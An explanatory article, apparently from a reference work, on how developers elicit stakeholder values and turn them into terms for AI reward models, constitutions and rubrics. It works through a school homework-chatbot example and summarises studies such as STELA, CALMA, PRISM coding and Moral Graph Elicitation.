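# Stakeholder elicitation of user values for AI reward models and constitutions

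## Value terms, reward models and user models

Stakeholder elicitation of user values is a way to decide what an AI system's training should reward. Developers ask the people the system will affect what matters to them, turn the answers into defined terms, and write those terms into the training objective. Such elicitation predates this kind of training. Since the 1980s, Batya Friedman and colleagues in human–computer interaction have developed value sensitive design, which brings moral values into a product while its designers can still change it. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) treats it as one of a family of such approaches and adopts its distinction between direct stakeholders, who use a technology, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it.

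Suppose a secondary school wants a homework chatbot built on a large language model. The students want correct answers quickly, and they don't want to feel stupid for asking. The teachers want students to do the thinking themselves, because they can't tell from a chatbot's work which students need help. Parents want good marks, and several also want to know what happens to the messages their children type. The students are direct stakeholders. The teachers and parents may never open the app, but its results affect them.

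A fourteen-year-old asks for x in the equation 3x + 7 = 22. Response A gives x = 5 with two lines of working. Response B asks what she could do to both sides to get rid of the 7. Training has to favour one of these responses, and the stakeholders would disagree about which.

### Comparisons, constitutions and rubrics

Developers commonly start from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) describes the basic method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better and use these to train a reward model, which gives a prompt and response a single score. The reward model is usually a second language model with a small added layer that outputs the score. Finally, developers adjust the first model so that its responses score higher.

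The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of pairwise comparison, connects the judgments to the numbers. For a prompt x and responses a and b with scores r(x, a) and r(x, b):

P(a preferred to b | x) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))] = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the predicted chance that a person picks A is about 73%. Training lowers the average of the loss −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all recorded pairs, as given in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026). In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to both leaves every prediction the same.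 This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises against reading a raw score as an absolute utility.

The judgments themselves may be unreliable. People make them under instructions and time pressure, and a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Lambert adds that the whole method relies on a proxy, since developers assume that what labellers reward in a controlled setting matches what later users want. At the school, the labellers might well be contractors who have never met one of its students, and they would include no parents unless somebody arranged it.

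A constitution, a written set of principles, can replace much of this work. The central idea of Constitutional AI, as Fortune (2026) describes it, is that the model critiques and revises its own responses against the principles during training, so developers rely less on human feedback. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that Claude also uses its constitution to produce training conversations and rank possible responses. Such rankings can replace human comparisons, with the model applying the principles as a judge. The school's constitution might include the sentence "Help students to find the answer themselves before giving it." But Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, remarks that Claude's published constitution gives little context on how it is used in training. If the school's constitution came with as little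 explanation, a teacher could check that it included her sentence but not know how the sentence had affected the assistant.

Rubrics are more specific than constitutions. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat a constitution as a set of global criteria, fixed before any prompt arrives, and a rubric as the criteria for one prompt or one kind of prompt. For the equation, a rubric might list "gives x = 5 or leads the student towards it", "leaves at least one step to the student" and "stays under sixty words". A judge scores the response on each criterion separately, and a weighted sum of the scores is the reward. Somebody has to choose the criteria and the weights. In a template that Lambert reproduces, a language model chooses both, giving each criterion an integer weight from 1 to 10. A developer who adopts this template without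 further thought lets a model make the decisions that elicitation would give to people.

One line of notation covers all of these methods. It adapts Shan and Shao's formula:

R = Σₖ wₖ · fₖ(prompt, response, user estimate)

Each fₖ is a value term, a named and defined consideration such as accuracy or support for independent learning, and it outputs a score for the response. Each wₖ is a weight that sets how much that term counts relative to the others. Shan and Shao's criteria take only the prompt and the response as inputs. The formula here adds a third input, which is whatever the system treats as true about the person asking. This input doesn't change the accuracy score, since x is 5 whoever asks, but it can reverse the score for independent learning. The table uses invented scores between 0 and 1 and weights that the teachers might choose.

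| Value term | Weight | A, method new to her | B, method new to her | A, checking finished work | B, checking finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Support for independent learning | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Brevity | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| R | | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.68 |

B scores higher if the student is new to such equations, but A scores higher if she has already solved this one on paper and wants to check her work, even though the weights and both responses are the same. Changing the weights can also change the result. If they were 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, as students might prefer, A would score higher even when the method is new to her, by 0.88 to 0.83.

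The notation describes a rubric almost literally. A constitution names its terms in prose and may rank them by priority, but it leaves the judge to weigh them. A reward model trained on comparisons returns a number for R without showing any terms or weights.

Designers also choose how to combine scores. Instead of adding them up, *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats the pattern of satisfied criteria as evidence about one underlying quality, much as a psychologist estimates ability from test answers. It reports a gain of 1.7 points over a standard reinforcement learning method, averaged across four sets of tasks. However, the method assumes that every criterion indicates the same underlying quality. That may suit a rubric for a medical answer, but it does not suit the school, where brevity and independent learning conflict and no common quality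 underlies them.

A more basic worry is that the weights make all values tradeable against one another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to treating values as features of a reward function, as the notation does. Some choices do not seem to work that way, such as choosing between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a materially secure country without political freedom. A person may find neither option better, but may not find them equal either. The school can probably accept a sum that trades brevity against hints. It is much less clear that anyone can say how many exam marks a child's privacy is worth. Yet a single numerical reward will include some such rate, whether or not a stakeholder ever agreed to it, unless the developers take privacy out of the sum and treat it as a fixed limit.

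### Why a choice does not reveal its reason

"What users want" can mean several things. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets for an AI system. These can differ even when a student makes a homework request such as "write my essay on the causes of the First World War".

- Her instruction is to write the essay.
- Her intention is to have something by nine tomorrow that the teacher will accept.
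- Her revealed preference, the one her behaviour shows, is for finished text, because she has picked it every time so far.
- Her informed preference is what she would want if she were rational and knew the relevant facts, including that she will sit the June exam with pen and paper.
- Her interest is whatever is good for her, wanted or not, and here that is presumably learning to build an argument.
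- Values concern what the assistant morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. They bring in people outside the conversation, such as the classmates who wrote their own essays.

Gabriel argues against aligning AI with preferences alone because people sometimes want what harms them, sometimes want to control or hurt others, and often adapt their wants to what they have learned to expect. For example, a student who has always done badly may ask only for enough help to pass, and an assistant that satisfied this preference would help to keep her doing badly. Gabriel therefore favours principles based on values. But he grants that in practice a system can align only with people's beliefs about value, so somebody must decide whose beliefs count.

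Asking stakeholders what they find important does not quite settle what is morally valuable. Van de Poel notes that people may find it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender, and that this does not make discrimination morally valuable. He wants stakeholders' answers to be critically examined through deliberation, without leaving the final judgment to the designers or their clients.

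If the student picks response A over B, she may have been in a hurry, known the method already, found B patronising, or trusted the response that looked more finished. Each reason fits her choice, but they could lead to different choices next time. If she was in a hurry, she might take the hint on a Saturday morning; if B annoyed her, she might accept a better-worded hint on any evening. Gabriel describes the general problem, which Ng and Russell named degeneracy: for any observed behaviour, a large set of reward functions would make that behaviour optimal.

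Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace the difficulty to the concept of a preference. A preference only orders two options. It is "thin", in the philosophers' sense, because it doesn't include the reason one option is better. Values such as honesty or health are "thick" because they describe a thing as well as praise it. They argue that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, so a developer who has only the preferences will struggle to predict what the person would endorse in new cases.

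More comparisons would help up to a point. A developer who suspects that tone is the reason for students' choices can show them polite and blunt hints of equal length and see whether their choices change. But this works only for reasons that somebody has thought to test, and it cannot separate the reasons a student stands by from those she would reject on later reflection.

Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, want to observe people's justifications along with their actions. They do not propose replacing choices with a questionnaire, because direct questions about values often produce incomplete, hypothetical answers that do not match real behaviour. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, points to the long-known gap between what people say they prefer and what they do, and to an experiment in which roughly half the participants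 chose in ways that standard models of rational preference cannot accommodate. Stated values and choices are therefore both imperfect evidence. It is more useful to ask the student specifically why she chose A this evening, while both responses are still in front of her.

### From answers to a training objective

Even a well-explained answer is too vague to train on. If a teacher says she chose B because she cares about independence, nobody can score a response for "independence" until someone defines it. The usual tool for this is the values hierarchy, which van de Poel (2013) proposed in *Translating Values into Design Requirements*. It has a value at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) uses privacy as an example. In a certain setting, stakeholders may take privacy to require three norms: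 informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erasure. The design requirement for consent is then an explicit opt-in, and the one for confidentiality is a particular kind of encryption.

For the school, the value might be independent learning. One norm might be "the student does the step that the exercise is meant to practise", and one requirement might be "the response does not carry out that step unless the student has already tried it". The whole chain from value to requirement is a value specification, and a judge can apply the requirement as a criterion.

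The levels do not follow logically from one another. Aizenberg and van den Hoven stress that a norm which captures privacy in one setting may be inadequate or irrelevant in another, and that people can reject any proposed move from one level to the next. Each item is there "for the sake of" the one above it, which gives a teacher something specific to dispute. She can accept the value and the norm and still say that a student in tears at midnight should simply be given the step.

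Liscio and colleagues divide the work differently, because they begin from many people's behaviour and not from one agreed value. Their three steps are:

- identification, which finds the values relevant to a particular context;
- estimation, which works out how each stakeholder ranks those values;
- aggregation, which combines the individual rankings into a ranking for the group.

They add that the steps affect one another. In their example, a citizen named Amber takes part in an online consultation on pandemic rules, and her estimated values differ noticeably from the group's. The list of values may have missed something she cares about, the software may have estimated her values incorrectly, or the method for combining the rankings may be at fault. The designers would need to revisit a different step in each case.

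Van de Poel's account of the design process runs from stakeholder analysis and elicitation through specification and value conflicts to testing and monitoring. Together with the three steps above it yields a sequence of six for an AI system:

1. Choose stakeholders. The school decides whether to ask only the students or also teachers, parents and perhaps the younger children who will inherit the assistant.
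2. Elicit what they value, by a survey, interview, ranking task, vote, workshop or some mixture.
3. Define terms. "Independence" becomes a value term with a scoring rule, and people who used the word differently find out that they did.
4. Settle conflicts and weights. Students and teachers disagree about A and B, and the objective can contain only one set of numbers at a time.
5. Encode the result in a reward model, a constitution or a rubric.
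6. Check the trained system against what people asked for, and revise.

Van de Poel's account has no separate phase for encoding. It is separate here because developers cannot fit a value term into a language model the way an engineer fits airbags into a car. They can only reward responses that seem to exhibit the value and see what training produces. The sixth step is also less final than its place in the list suggests. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers, found that the term "value alignment" was used loosely and inconsistently, and defined it as an ongoing process between people and machines.

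### What the system holds about its user

Some value terms are user-dependent, meaning that even with a good definition, nobody can score them without estimating the user's state, such as her ability, wishes or vulnerability. Helpfulness is one such term, and support for independent learning is another, as the table showed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that one must estimate a person's goals before judging whether an action is helpful to them.

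The estimate comes from a user model, the information that a system holds or infers about a particular user and that shapes its responses. A user model can be readable text, such as the note "Year 9, shaky on negative numbers, likes short hints", which the assistant loads at the start of each session. It can be a learned vector, such as forty numbers fitted to one student's past choices, which a personalised reward model takes as an extra input. Or it can consist of internal activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes a message. A student's spelling and phrasing may shift these numbers so that she gets a simpler explanation, as if a note had said "about eleven years old".

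The student can read the note and correct it if the school lets her see it. The forty numbers have no labels. For the activations, finding out what the assistant has taken her for requires something like a probe, which is a small classifier trained to recover a trait from them, or a dashboard that displays the results. A user model that no user, stakeholder or auditor can read is called a hidden user model. With a hidden user model, the teachers might approve every weight and every word of the definition of "support for independent learning" and still be unable to find out whether the assistant took this student for a beginner or for someone checking her work.

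## Choosing stakeholders and asking what they value

A school has to find out that somebody cares about independent learning before it can write "support for independent learning" into a training objective. Designers can use value sensitive design to do this. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning) divides the work into three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat as the product develops. In conceptual investigations, they identify the stakeholders and the values at stake, largely by thinking and reading. In empirical investigations, they learn from the stakeholders directly. In technical investigations, they examine which features of the product help or hinder what the stakeholders value.

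### Finding the people who never log in

A designer starts the conceptual work by listing the direct and indirect stakeholders and then sets out how each group could gain or lose, following the practical steps in the Public Sphere Project's *value sensitive design*.

Chen and Zhu (2019), in *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design*, identified the stakeholders of a tool that draws a university class's online discussion as a network. The direct stakeholders were instructors and students, with students who would use the tool listed separately from those who would refuse it. The indirect stakeholders included academic advisers who hear from instructors when a student goes quiet, staff who support the software, and future classes whose discussions someone may compare with this one. The list led Chen and Zhu to notice that placing inactive students at the edge of the picture helps an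 instructor see who is dropping out but may also embarrass those students in front of their classmates. They relied on their own knowledge of such classes and interviewed no one, so the embarrassment was a well-founded guess that somebody still had to check with students.

Two categories may be too few. In *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, a paper on recommender systems, Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) also distinguish downstream stakeholders, who live with the choices users make, and third parties such as regulators. If a system recommends children's books to teachers, the teachers are the users and the children and parents are downstream. They also count the organisation that runs the system as a stakeholder, since it has its own goals. For the homework assistant, next year's maths teacher is downstream, because she will inherit a class that either can or can't solve 3x +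 7 = 22 unaided. The company that sells the assistant presumably wants students to use it often, and it is better to list that interest than to let it influence the results unnoticed.

If the school asked only its users, it would ask only students. With the weights that students might prefer, Response A scored higher even for a student who was new to the method. Independent learning would have almost no weight in the objective, even though nobody had lied or made a mistake.

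Asking only paid annotators also leaves out objections to the criteria themselves. According to *Desired behaviors*, a study of alignment as a form of machine learning ethics, annotators commonly judge examples for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Researchers at Anthropic chose these three criteria partly because they were "simple and memorable", and other companies adopted them with small changes. An annotator can therefore report that one response is more helpful than another, but not that helpfulness was the wrong criterion.

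Developers can't reliably guess what users would say. In *Practitioners Versus Users*, Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users and 10 practitioners of recommender systems on Chinese shopping and services platforms. Both groups recognised values such as fairness and privacy, but they approached fairness from different perspectives, and users thought practitioners weren't doing enough about privacy.

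### What each format can draw out

Once the school has its list, it has to choose how to ask. The table compares six formats. The costs are rough.

| Format | What goes in | What comes out | Cost | Typical distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended survey | One or two broad questions | Short answers in people's own words | Minutes per person, then a lot of reading | Salience: people name whatever bothered them recently |
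| Ranking with written reasons | A prompt and several responses | An order, and a reason for it | Several minutes per prompt | Framing: nobody can choose a response that isn't there |
| Value interview | A real or invented case, with follow-up questions | Reasons, priorities and conflicts within one person | About an hour each, plus transcription | Interviewer influence; hypothetical answers if the case is invented |
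| Vote on statements | Short statements to accept or reject | Counts of agreement and division | Seconds per vote | Framing: the wording decides what a "yes" means |
| Diary | A request to record incidents for a week or two | Cases from actual use | Little staff time, steady effort from participants | Salience: people record what annoyed them |
| Workshop | Cases, a facilitator and other stakeholders | Terms and definitions that a group has argued over | Several hours, a facilitator and usually pay | Facilitator influence; deference to whoever has status |

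Several of these formats work with hundreds of people or more. The PRISM survey used open questions, OpenAI has collected rankings with reasons, the "moral graph" project used a chatbot to conduct its interviews, and Anthropic held a vote on the Polis platform.

A vote is easy to run, but it gives the school little information about the people who lose. *Envisioning Communities* (2021), a paper on participatory AI projects, gives the example of a community whose majority favours a polluting factory beside a river, while the people who live at the site object. The same thing could happen at the school if most students voted for "Answers should be as short as possible" and the few who need each step spelled out voted against it. Even an accurate count would omit the minority's reason for objecting, which a developer needs to write a better term.

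Interviews are better at bringing out reasons. In *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, Liao and Muller (2019) asked people to complete unfinished stories. In one, new parents order a robot nanny from a website, and the story breaks off while they are choosing its attributes. Liao and Muller found that interviews drew out the reasoning behind participants' choices, including which values came first and where they conflicted, though only six volunteers had taken part in the interviews, writing tasks and short group workshop. The story's wording may also influence the answers. Before the gap, it lists personality, skin colour and gender as things to choose, and after the gap it describes the friends' choices, which Liao and Muller included to nudge participants towards social considerations. A participant who writes about skin colour may never have thought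 of it unprompted. The answers are also all hypothetical, since nobody has bought a robot nanny.

In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tried to minimize such prompting in a workshop process for an assistant that teaches history. One group consisted of MIT students and the other of professionals from India. The researchers explained the task with examples from an unrelated subject to avoid suggesting values. Participants then chatted with the model about any history they liked, labelled the values they saw in its responses, and met to discuss the labels. The MIT group's labels for a single paragraph about Thanksgiving ranged from "factual" and "dry" to "racially biased". Both groups used the label "bias", but the Indian group stressed religious and colonial bias while the MIT group was concerned with race and cultural framing, so counting labels alone would have made the groups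 appear to agree.

The pilot also showed that people do not produce values on request. Early participants labelled passages "summary" and "introduction", and more value-like labels appeared only after the researchers improved the training. But teaching participants what a value label looks like seems bound to influence the labels they write. Soni and colleagues also warn that group discussions can reproduce society's power relations. At the school, for example, a fourteen-year-old is unlikely to contradict her maths teacher in front of him. Soni and colleagues suggest smaller sessions as one remedy.

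### How much the researchers supply

Three larger studies differ in how much material the researchers brought to the participants, and this affected what each could find.

For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) ran eight 90-minute online focus groups between December 2022 and March 2023. The 44 participants came from four communities in the United States: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asian people. Each was paid $75 an hour. Experts on hate speech had first listed harmful themes for each community, and the researchers had used one chatbot to provoke another into conversations on those themes. They selected conversations that were neither plainly harmless nor plainly toxic. Participants rated six to nine of these for appropriateness before the session, discussed them with a moderator, and rated them again. Two of the researchers then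 turned the participants' comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked whether the rules were faithful to what people had said.

Bergman and colleagues sorted these community rules and three sets of developers' rules into ten categories, sometimes placing one rule in several. Harmlessness accounted for about 11% of the placements in the community set, compared with 31% for Claude's rules at the time, 38% for DeepMind's Sparrow and 73% for Llama 2. Impartiality accounted for 21% in the community set, 4% for Sparrow and none for the other two. The participants wanted sources for factual claims and less certainty on complicated social questions. Some of Claude's rules concerned existential risk, but none of the community rules did. However, every conversation the participants discussed had grown from a theme about harmful speech towards their own community, which would make impartiality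 come up often and existential risk hardly at all, whatever they thought about either.

One result is harder to attribute to the material. Participants in three of the four communities objected to chatbots making assumptions about users, and the researchers merged these objections into a rule against assuming a user's identity, preferences or intentions unless the user has stated them. In one conversation, a chatbot tells a prospective doctoral student from rural Southeast Asia that she is no longer "underprivileged" because she has worked for five years. The rule is a stakeholder demand about the user model, although nobody had asked participants about user models. It would also cause trouble for the homework assistant, which can't support independent learning without estimating what the student already knows.

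In *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics*, Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Vogeler and Kowald (2025) gave participants topics and a few provocative statements to discuss. They studied recommendations in Monasterium.net, an online archive of more than 685,000 medieval documents. They chose 25 experts from over 70 candidates, using a partly automated score to balance roles and gender, and formed five groups of five: upstream stakeholders (such as archivists), providers, system operators, consumers (such as researchers and students) and downstream users (such as publishers). Each group met for an hour in March 2025.

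All five groups wanted recommendations to be relevant and to suit the context, though they meant different things by this. They largely rejected popularity as a reason to recommend a document. One downstream participant thought a charter more promising if "nobody looked [at it] the last 150 years". Members of the same group also disagreed. One researcher wanted only the charters he was looking for, while another wanted the system to challenge her. The team used the transcripts to derive eight directions for measuring recommendations, such as whether researchers eventually use a recommended document in their work, but has not yet tested them.

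In an hour, five people discussing three topics have about four minutes each per topic. One of the provocative statements was that a researcher doesn't need the reasons for a recommendation if it is relevant to her work. Scholars were very likely to object to that, so the wording probably explains some of the broad support for transparency. The paper suggests that the participants' ties to major organisations ensure that the findings generalise. This seems too strong for 25 experts who were all connected to one archive, especially as the paper acknowledges that non-expert users were underrepresented.

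Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, gave participants the least guidance about which values to consider. They asked 12 researchers to keep a "misalignment diary" for two weeks, recording moments when a language model's response did not fit the situation. Each entry included the prompt, the response, what the participant did about it and how it ended. Each participant then joined one of four workshops, lasting about three hours, and worked from what had happened to why it mattered and which value was at stake. The researchers running the workshops explained what they meant by a value but gave no list of values. In the second half of each workshop, each group restated one problem as a goal and designed ways for users to act on it.

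Few diary entries were obviously about ethics. The model invented sources, or called code "bulletproof" when it didn't work. One participant asked for publications on movements against slavery and received mostly American material. The model advised another, who was planning research with vulnerable people, to involve participants in the middle of mental health crises. Values such as research integrity, care and sustainability emerged from these incidents only in discussion. Arzberger and colleagues conclude that values were rarely explicit and became visible when something broke down. The participants' remedies ranged from sliders for competing values to not using the model at all, which several groups considered a legitimate response.

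A misalignment diary reveals values that a system visibly violates, but misses those it undermines while pleasing its user. The student who gets the answer x = 5 in two lines has nothing to complain about, so she leaves her diary blank on the evenings that would worry her teacher most. Participants also struggled in the later stages to get from an incident to a value and from a value to a design, since the researchers had supplied less and left more of the work to them.

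### What twelve or forty-four people can show

Samples this small can find value terms. They cannot estimate how common a value is. Suppose a share p of the school's students hold a value, and everyone who holds it would mention it. The chance that at least one of n randomly chosen students mentions it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 12 students, a value that a fifth of the school holds has a 93% chance of coming up. A value that one student in twenty holds has only a 46% chance, which rises to 90% with 44 students. These figures are too high, because people don't mention everything they care about. If only half of the students who held the more common value mentioned it, the 93% would fall to 72%.

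It is much harder to learn how common a value is. If 4 of the 12 students mention privacy, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of the whole school that would mention it runs from about 14% to 61%. A developer who set the weight for privacy at one third would be treating the estimate as more precise than it is. Even that interval assumes random selection, which none of the three studies used. Arzberger and colleagues recruited through their own academic networks, and Bergman and colleagues recruited by community and required fluent English.

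Deliberate selection is often better than a random draw for finding terms. A school that worries about missing the one student in twenty who has dyslexia can invite several students with dyslexia. It should also pay participants where it can, as *Envisioning Communities* urges, because unpaid participation easily becomes a way to take people's knowledge and give them nothing back. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), which concerns healthcare chatbots, favours methods that let community members shape how they take part.

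### Values that appear only in use

Arzberger and colleagues object to the whole sequence of steps. They hold that values are situated, meaning that context, experience and local norms shape them, and that people often discover what they value only when a system violates it. A list fixed before deployment will therefore miss much of what matters. They want users to be able to shape a model's behaviour during a conversation.

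The objection is a good one against a single round of questions but weaker against elicitation in general, because developers can repeat it once people are using the system. Chen and Zhu describe a second project that did this while developing a tool to recommend new Wikipedia editors to the volunteer groups that organise articles on a subject. An initial survey of 59 members from 17 groups showed that organisers objected to automatic invitations and wanted the final say, so the tool suggested editors and left people to invite them. For six months, the team sent weekly recommendations, asked for reactions and revised the algorithms. In one revision, the team set a threshold so that one of the algorithms would suggest an editor only after five relevant edits in the previous month. It took months of use to find a sensible threshold, although the organisers' wish for control had been clear from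 the start.

A homework assistant would probably follow the same pattern. Teachers can say before launch that they value independent learning, but discover how many hints are too many only after students have used the assistant for a few months. The assistant still needs some initial terms, because it has to respond to its first student before any user has had a chance to object.

Repeated elicitation has its own problems. People who have used a system for six months may have adjusted their expectations to it, and those who disliked it most have left. Taking part also requires effort. One diary keeper had no interest in learning prompting tricks, and Arzberger and colleagues accept that users shouldn't have to repair systems they didn't build. They want participation to be optional and developers to remain responsible for harm.

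### A plan for the homework assistant

The school could carry out a first round in about a month, while students try an off-the-shelf chatbot.

- Twenty-four students keep a diary for two weeks, with their parents' consent. They include some with dyslexia, some who are new to English and some who would rather not use a chatbot. They copy down every third exchange, whether it went well or badly, and add a line on why it did or didn't help. This catches the evenings when nothing seemed to go wrong.
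- The same students see pairs of responses like A and B, taken from their own diaries, and write down which they would choose tonight and why.
- Eight teachers from different subjects each give an interview about a recent piece of homework that they could not judge. The interviewer then shows them some anonymous diary entries, including ones that pleased the student.
- All parents receive two open questions: what they hope the assistant will do for their child, and what they would object to, including who may read the messages. Somebody telephones a dozen of those who don't reply.
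- Learning support staff, and the teachers who will take these classes next year, say what students must be able to do without help by September.
- Everyone answers one question about the user model: what may the assistant assume about a student, and how should it find out?

Students and teachers then argue about the cases, first separately and then together with a facilitator from outside the school. They should leave with candidate terms, each attached to a real exchange. Six weeks after launch, the school asks again, starting with the students who have stopped using the assistant.

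## Turning what people say into defined value terms

After its first round of questions, the school has diary entries, interview transcripts and emails from parents. A student has written "don't just give me it", a teacher has said "I want them to do the thinking", and a mother hopes her daughter will "stand on her own feet". To turn these comments into value terms, someone labels each passage with what it asks for, groups similar labels, names and defines each group, merges duplicates and looks for anything left out. Researchers who analyse text call the labels "codes" and call a list of codes with their definitions a "codebook".

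### Coding the answers

A coder can invent codes as she reads or apply an existing codebook. Inventing codes keeps her close to people's own words, but another coder may produce a different list. Using an existing codebook makes counts comparable, but she may overlook values it doesn't include.

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed answers from PRISM, a survey of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers across 75 countries. The survey asked people to write two to five sentences telling a language model how to behave, whatever its task, and the answers averaged 40 words. One researcher read them all and labelled 400 without a preset list of codes. They then had a language model read the answers one by one and build its own codebook. Its early codes were useful, but as it read more answers, the codes became too broad or repeated one another, and the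 model rarely corrected them.

They therefore adapted an existing codebook, ValueCompass, which draws on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. They added codes for human likeness and for seeking a relationship with the user. They also rewrote three existing codes. For example, "social order" came to cover attitudes to AI guardrails. A request for a value scored 1, a mixed or unclear mention 0, and a request for its opposite −1.

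The first researcher coded every answer, a second person independently coded a tenth of them, and a language model coded the whole set. To compare the coders, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which two coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the code. Suppose two coders each find "privacy" in 5 of 100 emails from parents, but only 2 emails are on both lists. They agree on 94 of the 100 emails, mostly because neither applied the code. They would agree on about 90.5 by chance, so κ is only 0.37.

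Agreement between the two human coders had a weighted average of 0.49, which researchers usually call moderate. Agreement between the model and the first researcher was 0.55 on the same sample and 0.51 on the full set. Those two figures are harder to interpret because she had seen the model's results before coding the full set and thought they had made her more alert to requests for obedience.

The human coders disagreed mainly because each had a stable but different understanding of certain codes, such as "customisation". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale expect that writing the codebook together would help, which seems right. A low kappa can therefore result from a vague definition as well as from careless coding. If two attentive people can't agree on whether an answer asks for customisation, the term needs a clearer definition before anyone trains a model to provide customisation.

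The codebook also had no code for specific requests about brevity or language style, because the analysis concerned broader values. If the school had used it, brevity would have disappeared from the list before anyone could discuss how much weight to give it.

### A shared word and a shared term

The table shows how many of the 1,500 participants wanted or rejected some of the coded values. It uses plainer names for several codes.

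| Value | Wanted | Mixed or unclear | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Friendliness and care | 348 | 8 | 6 |
| Usefulness | 334 | 0 | 0 |
| Politeness | 331 | 4 | 4 |
| Safety from harm | 319 | 10 | 0 |
| Customisation | 183 | 3 | 17 |
| Human likeness | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Guardrails | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influencing users | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Truthfulness is the only value that more than a quarter of participants requested (49%), and nobody opposed it. Most of those who wanted it wrote only words such as "factual" or "accurate". The rest explained it in quite different ways. Some wanted the model to present all sides so they could decide for themselves. Others wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, and a smaller group mentioned procedures such as peer review. Some wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect.

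Suppose a student asks the homework assistant whether the Treaty of Versailles caused the Second World War. One response gives the view most historians hold, with references. Another sets out four competing views and lets her decide. Two people who both asked for truthfulness could disagree about which response is better without either misunderstanding the facts. The 49% therefore shows only that many people used similar words. To get a shared term, developers need a definition that would lead those people to score the same response similarly.

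Of the 229 participants who mentioned human likeness, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. A better definition might remove some of this disagreement. A person who dislikes "robotic" replies may only want natural sentences, while a person who finds human-like AI "very creepy" may object to pretended feelings, and one assistant could satisfy both. But some participants knowingly asked for an illusion of empathy, and a better definition won't reconcile them with those who want the assistant to keep its distance.

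Many people also attached conditions to what they wanted. One wrote that the model should never sound human "unless otherwise asked", and others wanted replies to be age-appropriate if children might read them. The survey had asked people to describe how the model should adapt to different contexts, so the answers can't show how often people would make such distinctions unprompted. Value terms still need room in their definitions for such conditions, because a choice between two responses doesn't record the difference between "by default" and "if requested", and a score of 1, 0 or −1 doesn't record it well.

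Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also suggest that because well-funded models still invent facts, current training methods must be failing to identify what users want. That inference seems hasty, since a developer may know that users want accuracy and be unable to provide it. Their check of 50 PRISM conversations is more useful evidence. They found 12 responses with factual claims, 9 of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. This is a very small number, but it illustrates how someone can ask for truthfulness in a survey and then reward an error she hasn't noticed.

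The counts are also a poor guide to importance. Only 30 people asked for privacy, but people may not ask for something they take for granted.

### Moral Graph Elicitation

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, try to clarify vague words during the interview itself. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use in making choices and that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend needs it to be open and wants it to allow an intimate conversation. Being open is merely instrumental, so only the intimacy counts as a value. Their five-step method, Moral Graph Elicitation, therefore asks people what they pay attention to when they choose.

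1. **Interview.** The participant picks one of three questions that a chatbot might receive. They come from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework, and someone asking which weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. A chatbot running on GPT-4 asks what a good reply should consider. If the participant offers a slogan or a rule, it asks about a time when she lived by it, or about someone she admires for doing so, and what that person paid attention to.
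2. **Values card.** The model turns the conversation into a card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, lists signs of genuine curiosity in the user and opportunities to guide the user towards their passions. The participant can ask for changes.
3. **Deduplication.** The software looks for similar cards that already exist, and a language model decides whether any of them expresses the same value. If one does, the participant sees that card and says how well it represents her. If none does, her own card joins the collection.
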